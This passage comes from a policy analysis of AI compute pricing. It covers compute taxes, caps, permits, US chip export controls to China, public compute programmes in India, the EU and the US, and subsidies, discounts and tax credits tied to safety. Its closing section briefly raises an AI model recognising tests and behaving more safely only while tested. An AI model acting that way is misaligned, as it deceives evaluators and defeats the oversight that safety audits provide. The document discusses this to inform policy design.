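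Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a token tax that avoids slowing development. It would apply only to final consumers, so a company buying a chatbot service for its business wouldn't pay it. Their worked example uses a 10 per cent rate. The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* points out that a tax that sharply reduces AI use also shrinks the revenue it can raise, so one that raises a lot of money probably does little to slow AI down.

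Any large tax would also cause harms that these models don't include. ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026) argues that a tax would discourage companies, especially smaller ones, from adopting AI and would slow uses such as drug development and fraud detection.

### A price or a limit

A tax sets the price of compute and lets developers decide how much to buy, while a cap limits the amount they can use, at a cost to them that nobody knows in advance. Keep the Future Human, for example, proposes a cap of 10²⁷ operations on any training run and registration of runs above 10²⁵.

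*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* favours taxes for harms that grow smoothly with AI use, such as unemployment, and caps for catastrophes that may arrive suddenly. A tax is an awkward way to stop training runs known to be too dangerous, because it has to be set high enough to prevent exactly those runs. But a cap set too low could badly damage the industry, while one set too high has no effect until developers reach it.

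A tax also weakens as AI becomes more profitable, whereas a cap would still bind. If the prize doubles, compute with a 100 per cent tax is only as expensive relative to the prize as untaxed compute was before. Anthropic's annualised revenue more than doubled in a few months in early 2026, so a fixed tax rate could lose its effect within a year.

However, a cap on training runs does not limit most research. The same proposal estimates that final training runs use about 10 per cent of developers' research and development compute. It therefore recommends a hard limit on all research compute, a progressive tax below that limit, and a cap on single runs as a backstop. The tax and the cap would change as evidence came in. If they held developers back for long, the growing overhang would make the rules harder to enforce.

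Tradable permits would cap total compute and let the market set the permit price. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) takes this approach from pollution policy and describes a tax on operations as a simpler alternative. Trading works well for carbon because a tonne does the same harm wherever it is emitted. But an operation in a frontier experiment may be far more dangerous than one in a start-up's customer-service model, so a permit sold by the start-up to the frontier lab could raise total risk without changing total compute.

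The effect of a compute tax also depends on whether the government taxes chips or their use, a distinction that *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* takes from work by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood. A tax on owning chips makes a company less willing to buy more, but it doesn't raise the cost of another hour of training on chips the company already has. A tax on use raises the cost of every hour.

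### How developers could avoid a tax

Better algorithms probably weaken these policies more than anything else does. If θ is 2 and α and β are 0.5, doubling the price of compute raises the odds of avoiding a disaster by 41 per cent for any given spending. A new training method that needs 29 per cent less compute for the same performance cancels this gain, unless safety methods improve too. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every nine months, as it did for image classifiers, four and a half months of progress would cancel it. A tax also gives developers more reason to look for such methods.

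In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) count a switch to more efficient algorithms as a success for a tax if the switch reduces the harm that the tax targets. That makes sense when the harm is strain on the electricity grid, but when the harm is a dangerous capability, reaching it with half the electricity does not make anyone safer.

Developers could also move their data centres abroad. The Tax Foundation warns that Wyden's proposal could push investment overseas because it doesn't cover foreign data centres. But delay would deter some moves. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt data centre $550 million. If revenue stayed at its initial level, a 3 per cent tax would take more than seven years to cost that much. So an operator wouldn't move to Germany, where a project takes about 42 months, compared with 24 in the United States.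 A project in the United Arab Emirates takes about 22 months, so moving there might cause no delay, though war in the region is a risk.

A token tax is harder to escape by moving abroad, because the government collects it where customers use the model. But research has no customers to tax, so a developer could still train and test models abroad and pay tax only on what it sold at home.

Faivre and Cen also note that companies may restructure or stay just below a tax threshold. A frontier lab can't easily spread a large training run over dozens of 1-megawatt sites, but it might put research through a partner or label it as something else. A high threshold also leaves smaller rivals untaxed, which helps them catch up. A tax on all training might lead companies that adapt other developers' models to skip training that would have made those models safer for their customers.

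### Chip sales to China

Export controls raise the price of compute only for the countries they target. The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and closed several gaps a year later. Its policy has since changed direction several times. In April 2025 the government required a licence for Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market, and that summer it agreed to allow sales again. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell the much faster H200 to approved Chinese customers if the American government received 25 per cent of the sales, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began to review applications case by case. The November 2026 rules that affected Asian data centres tightened controls again.

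If Nvidia had to pay a quarter of each chip sale as a fee, it would have to raise its price by a third to earn as much per chip. A ban doesn't limit the price increase in this way, because a developer that can't buy legally has to buy from a smuggler, rent chips in another country or use a Chinese chip. These options have different prices, and smugglers' prices aren't published.

The controls may also make compute cheaper for American developers, because sellers have to find other buyers for chips that can't go to China. The fall in B300 rents after the November rules is weak evidence of this.

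Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the American advantage in total compute at about tenfold, which it equates to a lead of one to two years. It also cites projections from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, for the compute each country would add in 2026:

| Chips reaching China | American additions compared with Chinese ones |
|---|---|
| Controls with no smuggling | 31 times |
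| Controls with smuggling at its usual rate | 10 times |
| Direct sales of the advanced chip then under discussion | About 2 times |

If the American figure hardly changes between the first two rows, smuggled chips account for about two thirds of what China adds. The essay blames lobbying by chip companies and a budget of roughly $50 million a year at the agency that enforces the rules. Supporters of strict controls made these projections before the H200 decision, so the figures don't show what reached China in 2026. They suggest that enforcement and exemptions matter more than the wording of the ban.

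### Whether a longer lead makes AI safer

Supporters of controls argue that a longer lead gives the leader time to be careful. Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, in which a leader well ahead of safety pauses, supports this. The compute model gives partial support. Suppose one of two otherwise identical developers has to pay four times as much for compute:

| | Before | After, θ = 2 | Before | After, θ = 0.5 |
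|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader avoids a disaster | 96.2% | 96.6% | 85.5% | 86.5% |
| Follower avoids a disaster | 96.2% | 97.3% | 85.5% | 82.3% |
| Aggregate safety | 0.926 | 0.940 | 0.731 | 0.712 |

The leader becomes slightly safer in both cases. When θ is 2, it cuts its performance compute by 11 per cent and leaves its safety compute almost unchanged, because its rival is less of a threat.

The overall result depends on the follower. The controls cut its safety compute by 83 per cent when θ is 2 and by 74 per cent when θ is 0.5, so critics who expect a squeezed follower to cut back on safety are right about its effort. When θ is high, however, the follower's system is so much weaker that it ends up safer anyway. When θ is low, the lost safety work matters more, and the controls make a disaster more likely.

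This example treats each country as a single developer, which makes a lead look more useful for safety than it is. The five developers with the most compute are all American and fairly close to one another. If OpenAI slows down, Anthropic or Google can overtake it long before a Chinese company does. A lead over China gives these companies time to be careful only if they agree to use it that way or their government makes them.

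The lead leaves room for a lot of safety work. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the main American safety bills would add 1 to 2 per cent to the cost of training, which would reduce a tenfold advantage to about 9.8-fold. Even safety work that doubled the cost of every model would leave a fivefold advantage. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* replies that the real burden is lost speed. It argues that Facebook's roughly 2,000 legal staff, who make up 2.5 per cent of its workforce, slow the company by much more than that. If so, safety rules would reduce the lead by more than their cost implies, though perhaps still not by much if the lead is one or two years.

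A country trying to stay ahead in AI can also become less willing to use its lead to work on safety. CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026) recommends export controls to limit China's frontier AI, but warns that a race for strategic advantage could push aside concerns about misuse and loss of control. It suggests attaching basic safety and security conditions to approvals for AI infrastructure, so that companies would have to do some of this work regardless of the state of the race.

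Another argument against controls is that Chinese developers learn to do more with fewer chips when chips are scarce. In the compute model this would raise the follower's B and undo part of the controls' effect. Astral Codex Ten doubts this, because researchers in both countries already have strong reasons to save compute and Chinese models don't seem to be more efficient than American ones. The argument that controls speed up the growth of China's own chip industry seems stronger. Strange Loop Canon says the embargo is probably right but accepts that it helps Huawei, which makes competing chips. Controls could then widen the gap for some years and narrow it later, perhaps when the systems are more dangerous.

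This evidence covers chips, costs and model quality, but not safety effort. On the American side, Anthropic's figure is for one week in July 2026, and no Chinese developer seems to have published a comparable one. The policy reversals of 2025 and 2026 would have been good opportunities to compare safety spending in the two countries.

The effect on cooperation is just as uncertain. Stafford and Trager's model suggests that very effective controls could leave China too far behind for the United States to want a deal. But if both countries wanted a deal, the tools for enforcing controls would help. Astral Codex Ten notes that tags letting governments track chips' location and use would make smuggling harder and also help verify an international pause.

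## Policies that make compute cheaper: public programmes and discounts tied to safety

Some politicians want to tax compute, but several governments are paying to make it cheaper, mostly for universities, start-ups and small companies. These programmes could affect safety by helping new developers compete or by giving safety researchers chips they couldn't otherwise afford. A more targeted policy would give developers cheap compute only for safety work, or only if their systems pass a safety audit.

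### Public compute in India, Europe and the United States

India's government pays part of the cost when approved users rent chips from private companies, rather than buying chips for them, according to The Indian Express' *India’s GPU capacity may triple to 100,000 by 2026-end*. The IndiaAI Mission has a five-year budget of 103.7 billion rupees (about $1.1 billion). Financial Express' *Inside India’s Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance* lists 45.6 billion rupees of that for compute and puts the pool at more than 45,000 chips by June 2026.

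Start-ups, small companies, researchers, universities and government agencies can apply. They pay around 65 rupees (roughly 70 US cents) an hour, according to Singh in *India's AI compute race*. An H100 cost $2.74 an hour in October 2026, but the comparison is rough because the Indian pool includes chips of several makes.

The approved projects need only a small part of the pool. By August the government had approved 237 projects, totalling 9.3 million chip-hours, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). That would keep about 1,060 chips busy for a year. If the chips were as fast as H100s, OpenAI could do the same work in five and a half hours with the capacity it had at the end of 2025.

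The European Union's programme is larger, but nothing has been built yet. In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven "AI gigafactories", large computing centres for start-ups, industry, universities and public authorities. Qazinform's *EU opens race to build next generation AI Gigafactories* reports up to €10 billion of public money and an expected €20 billion or more from private investors. The EU itself will contribute at most €1 billion in the first phase and €4 billion in the second. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (Stan, 2026) reports that only about €1 billion has been committed so far.

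The EU and member states will jointly buy computing time with the public money, according to Bug.hr's *Europska unija pokrenula natječaj za AI gigatvornice*. The Commission expects to choose the winners in early 2027, and each site must start operating within 18 months of signing its contract. Each should have at least 100,000 advanced AI chips, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Євросоюз виділяє 10 млрд євро на створення семи потужних AI-гігафабрик*, which cites Reuters. The first phase may be much smaller. Libertatea's *Fabricile AI ale Europei primesc undă verde* says a site must first match Europe's most powerful existing AI factory, then triple its capacity.

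In the United States, the National AI Research Resource connects researchers with computing, data and models from public agencies and more than 25 companies. Its pilot has supported over 800 projects since January 2024, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*, but Congress hasn't made the resource permanent. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which runs the pilot, has announced $100 million for up to ten regional hubs. Most of the computing will have to come from the hubs' partners, because NSF plans to spend its money on coordination, staff and training.

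### Whether these programmes affect the race

None of the three gives a leading developer much cheaper compute. If each chip drew 2 kilowatts, including its server and cooling, a European site with 100,000 chips would need 200 megawatts, and all seven sites would need 1.4 gigawatts. Amazon alone has promised Anthropic up to 5 gigawatts. An NSF official quoted in FedScoop's *NSF’s AI agenda* expects the agency to be "priced out of" the most powerful computing, and wants researchers to have access to the next level down.

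Subsidies could create new rivals if governments concentrated them on a few companies. Hari Balaji of the consultancy EY India told Singh that India should do this because scale matters so much for frontier models. In the compute model of Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, adding a third developer usually lowers aggregate safety. Concentrated subsidies are therefore the policy most likely to make the race more dangerous, because they are the most likely to produce an Indian frontier company. India is a long way from having one. The largest of the three models it unveiled in November 2026 has 26 billion parameters, and the other two are much smaller.

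Some of the subsidised work might also have happened without a subsidy. Sahdev (2026) argues in *Why India’s AI mission is funding the wrong half* that compute is getting cheaper anyway and that India should spend more on data in its many languages. But chip rents rose for most of 2026, so a start-up that waited for cheaper chips could have paid more.

Even a small allocation can be useful to safety researchers outside the big companies. India's 9.3 million chip-hours would cover more than 18 million of the half-hour trials in Chen, Wen and Kirchner's automated alignment experiments, although research on the most capable models would also need access to those models.

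None of the three programmes seems to guarantee safety researchers a share of its compute. TelecomTalk's *Over 38,000 GPUs Onboarded on AI Compute Portal Under IndiaAI Mission* breaks down 190 Indian projects, with 78 from government bodies and only 36 from academics, early-stage researchers and students, but doesn't count safety projects separately. Omprakash Subbarao, who heads the research and development arm of the Indian Institute of Science, told Singh that he would give researchers in safety and multilingual language processing a basic allocation with very little paperwork.

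### How a safety grant can pay for capability

Reserving compute for safety is harder when the recipient is a developer that already does safety work. Suppose a developer plans to spend $50 million of its compute budget on safety and the other $450 million on capability. A government then gives it $20 million of compute that it may use only for safety.

The developer could use the whole grant for safety and cut its own safety spending from $50 million to $32 million. Total safety spending would then be $52 million, and capability spending would rise to $468 million. The developer would have met every condition of the grant, but only $2 million of the $20 million would have added to safety work. Both kinds of work would grow by 4 per cent, as they would after a small fall in the price of all compute. If θ is greater than α/β, the developer's system would become slightly less safe.

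Developers can easily move compute in this way. Gan quotes Anthropic describing its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it divides among research, model development, customers and internal use.

Developers in the compute model respond even less. If the grant is smaller than what they already spend on safety, they leave their safety and performance work unchanged and save the money.

A grant adds safety work if it is larger than what the developer would have spent on safety. In the example, a grant of $80 million would guarantee at least $80 million of safety work. A smaller grant can also add safety work if the developer has to maintain its own spending, but enforcing that condition requires knowing what the developer would have spent without the grant. If the developer's compute budget was about to double, and its safety budget with it, a promise to keep spending $50 million would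 still let the developer use the grant to replace the planned increase. A promise to maintain safety's share of compute would guard against this better.

Grants to outside researchers without their own chips avoid most of this problem, and any developer can use the results. In the compute model with α = 0.5, research that made everyone's safety methods 41 per cent more productive would improve safety as much as halving the price of safety compute.

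In Gan's model, safety compute is also more valuable early in a takeoff, because it lowers every later hazard. A developer that takes this compute from its customers and uses more of it early reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent without delaying any capability. Customers lose services worth 11.5 per cent of what they would have received during the takeoff. Cutting capability research as well improves the result by less than one percentage point at this budget. Reserving compute for safety could therefore help even if the capability budget stayed the same, provided the developer actually used it that way.

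### Cheaper compute for safety work only

A discount on each unit of safety compute works better than a fixed grant, because it also makes the next unit cheaper. It can be added to the earlier derivation for two identical developers by using separate prices, rₛ for safety compute and rₚ for performance compute. The right side of the equation that links safety to the price becomes

θβ · ln rₚ − α · ln rₛ + constant.

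A lower rₛ raises this whatever θ is. So in the model, cheaper safety compute always improves safety if α is at most ½ and θ isn't negative. The table gives the chance of a disaster, using the same invented values as before.

| | θ = 0.5 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Full price | 26.9% | 7.4% |
| Half price for all compute | 24.5% | 8.5% |
| Half price for safety compute only | 22.3% | 6.4% |

With θ at 2, the discount on safety compute leads developers to buy 74 per cent more of it. They also buy 13 per cent more performance compute, because their systems are now safer, and keep part of the discount as savings. Each dollar of discount adds about 85 cents' worth of safety compute, whereas a small fixed grant adds none.

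The discount fails if developers can label enough capability work as safety work. With θ at 2, a half-price discount on safety work alone lowers the chance of a disaster to 6.4 per cent, but the same discount on all work raises it to 8.5 per cent. The discount stops improving safety once developers can get it for about 59 per cent of their performance compute. With θ at 4, that threshold drops to about 32 per cent, so honest accounting matters most when safety gets harder quickly.

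### A discount for passing a safety audit

*Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* gives another example of a conditional subsidy, a discount for developers that pass a safety audit. Jensen and colleagues suggest future work on contracts in which a developer commits to a level of safety in return for cheaper compute, but they don't work out such a contract.

The compute model can show how a discount tied to safety might work. With θ at 2 and no contract, each of two identical developers has odds of about 25 to 1 of avoiding a disaster. If both promise to reach 50 to 1, the overall chance of a disaster falls from 7.4 to 3.9 per cent, and each developer's expected payoff rises from 0.30 to 0.36 of the prize, even if both pay full price for compute.

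Without a discount, developers won't keep the promise, because one that breaks it while its rival keeps it can expect 0.38. If keeping the promise also earns half-price compute, a developer that keeps it expects 0.37, while one that refuses the deal and pays full price expects 0.33, so both accept. In this example, any discount of more than about a fifth is enough.

But a developer that fooled the auditor to get the discount, and then chose its own level of safety, would expect 0.39. If both developers did this, the contract would amount to an ordinary price cut, and the chance of a disaster would be 8.5 per cent, higher than with no contract. If the only penalty were losing the discount, the audit would have to catch a cheating developer a little over a third of the time to remove the incentive to cheat. With a larger penalty, a weaker audit could be enough.

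The size of the discount is also a problem, because at half price the supplier gives up revenue worth 7.5 per cent of the prize for each developer. A cloud company would have little reason to offer such a discount unless it shared in the benefit or a government covered the lost revenue.

### Rewards and punishments in a race

In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), competitors, not governments, apply the incentives, which change a rival's speed rather than its taxes. A safe developer can give up some of its own speed to slow down an unsafe rival, for example by reporting misconduct, or to speed up a safe one by sharing knowledge or staff. Jensen and colleagues, however, describe this work as a study of government taxes on unsafe development and subsidies for safe development.

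Unsafe development is faster in their model, but it carries a risk of losing everything. If it is 1.5 times as fast, three things can happen:

- When the risk is above 78 per cent, developers choose safety without any incentive.
- Between 33 and 78 per cent, they would all be better off if everyone were safe, but they tend to develop unsafely anyway.
- Below 33 per cent, unsafe development gives them a better result even as a group.

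Punishment usually reduces unsafe development in the middle range more than rewards do. But very effective punishment also stops developers from taking risks below 33 per cent that would have benefited them, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation. Rewards don't have this drawback, but they work well only if they speed up the recipient by more than they slow down the giver. The researchers therefore prefer rewards when nobody knows the risk in advance, and punishment when people know early that it is high.

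That advice is less convincing for disasters that harm the public. In the model, only the developer that took the risk loses anything, so a 20 per cent risk is acceptable if the extra speed makes up for it. If outsiders would suffer too, some of what the paper calls over-regulation may be sensible. Rewards that speed up a safe developer, as cheap compute does, are also harmless in the model. But if safety gets harder with capability, a faster developer needs more safety work to stay safe.

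A follow-up paper, *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021), models a scheme in which developers choose whether to make a binding promise to act safely, and only those that break the promise face sanctions. The scheme gives good results in every version of the short race in the paper. It is close to the contract that Jensen and colleagues suggest, but the penalty is a sanction instead of a lost discount. Both need someone who can tell when a developer has broken its promise.

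### Audits, fines and subsidies in a supply chain

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that sells access to an AI model and several competing firms that build products on it. A travel agency, for example, might use the AI model in a chatbot that sometimes gives customers bad legal advice. Both the provider and the agency can pay for extra safety training. The paper's analysis covers frequent, fairly small accidents of this kind, not catastrophes.

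It also makes the displacement problem precise. Suppose a firm wants a safety level of 100 and the provider's training supplies 60, so the firm adds 40. If the provider raises its contribution to 90, the firm cuts its own to 10 and the total stays at 100. The total rises only when the provider alone supplies more than 100.

Which company should get a subsidy therefore depends on whether the firms are still paying for safety training. If they are, making their training cheaper raises total safety effort, while a small subsidy to the provider only replaces some of the firms' effort. If they have stopped, the subsidy needs to go to the provider.

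Fines for accidents can achieve the same result as subsidies. If the chance of an accident falls with the square root of the amount of safety training data, either doubling what an accident costs a firm or halving the cost of the training raises the safety level the firm wants by 59 per cent. Fines lower profits and may put firms off using AI, while subsidies cost public money. Minimum standards also work, though very strict ones could drive the provider out of the market.

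Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, with audits that measure safety correctly and fines large enough to make everyone comply. This may be reasonable for a travel chatbot, since a regulator can count complaints. Fines are much less useful against a disaster that is too large for any company to pay for, or that leaves nobody to enforce the fine.

### Tax credits for safety

In *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, the law professors Mirit Eyal and Yonathan Arbel propose using the tax system to make safety profitable. TaxProf Blog's *Eyal & Arbel* lists four measures: rewards for safety research, credits for customers who buy safe AI, rising tax penalties for companies that don't comply, and public research on AI safety paid for by those penalties.

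*Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) compares the research credit to the US Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which rewarded companies for developing treatments for rare diseases. Arbel argues that drug companies already had plenty of money, but the rewards changed what they spent it on. Regulators later approved hundreds of drugs for rare diseases. AI companies are also rich, so he expects a credit to influence a research director's decision about which team gets the next chips.

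Like a discount on safety compute, such a credit lowers the cost of doing more safety work, but it would also pay for work companies already do. Suppose a developer spends $50 million on safety, and a 20 per cent credit leads it to spend $58 million. A credit on all safety spending costs the government $11.6 million for $8 million of extra work. A credit only on spending above $50 million costs $1.6 million, but the government again has to know what the developer would have spent without the credit.

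A tax credit for customers could also influence developers abroad. Arbel suggests that a business might get a credit of, say, 10 per cent on each token it buys from a certified AI system. Foreign developers who wanted American customers would then have a reason to meet the standard, as foreign appliance makers did when the United States rewarded energy efficiency. But the credit would also raise sales of certified systems, which would increase the prize for winning the race. In the compute model, a larger prize encourages risk-taking.

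### When a safety measure is worth money

Arbel concedes that the most serious objection to research subsidies is that safety work is hard to tell from capability work. He replies that companies already have every reason to invest in capability, so an elaborate scheme to divert a modest safety subsidy would be irrational and could damage their reputation.

But a company could abuse the tax credit just by describing its existing work differently. Anthropic excluded work that advanced safety and capability equally from its published safety share. The credit would give it a reason to count that work as safety, and it could do so without lying.

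A government could reward results instead of spending, but test scores can mislead as well. Because many safety benchmarks track general capability, as Arbel acknowledges, a developer could earn a reward just for building a more capable model. Developers could also train models to do well on the certification test without making them safer elsewhere. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, using software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. An AI model that can tell when it is being tested might likewise behave more safely only during tests, even if nobody intended it to.

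Arbel argues that prestige is harder to fake than a tax claim. He proposes a presidential medal for AI safety and a public ranking of companies. As evidence, he points to a US workplace safety scheme whose members have injury rates about 50 per cent below their industries' averages. Some of that gap may exist because safer companies are more likely to join. A public ranking is also a score that companies will train for if customers and recruits care about it.

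Cheating would be harder if developers couldn't see the tests in advance and didn't pay the evaluators. A government could also pay for results that others can check, such as a published method that independent researchers have reproduced on several models. Paying for results suits work on jailbreaks and other failures that researchers can already test for. It helps less with systems that are more capable than their supervisors, because no test of their safety is yet reliable enough to decide who gets a discount.
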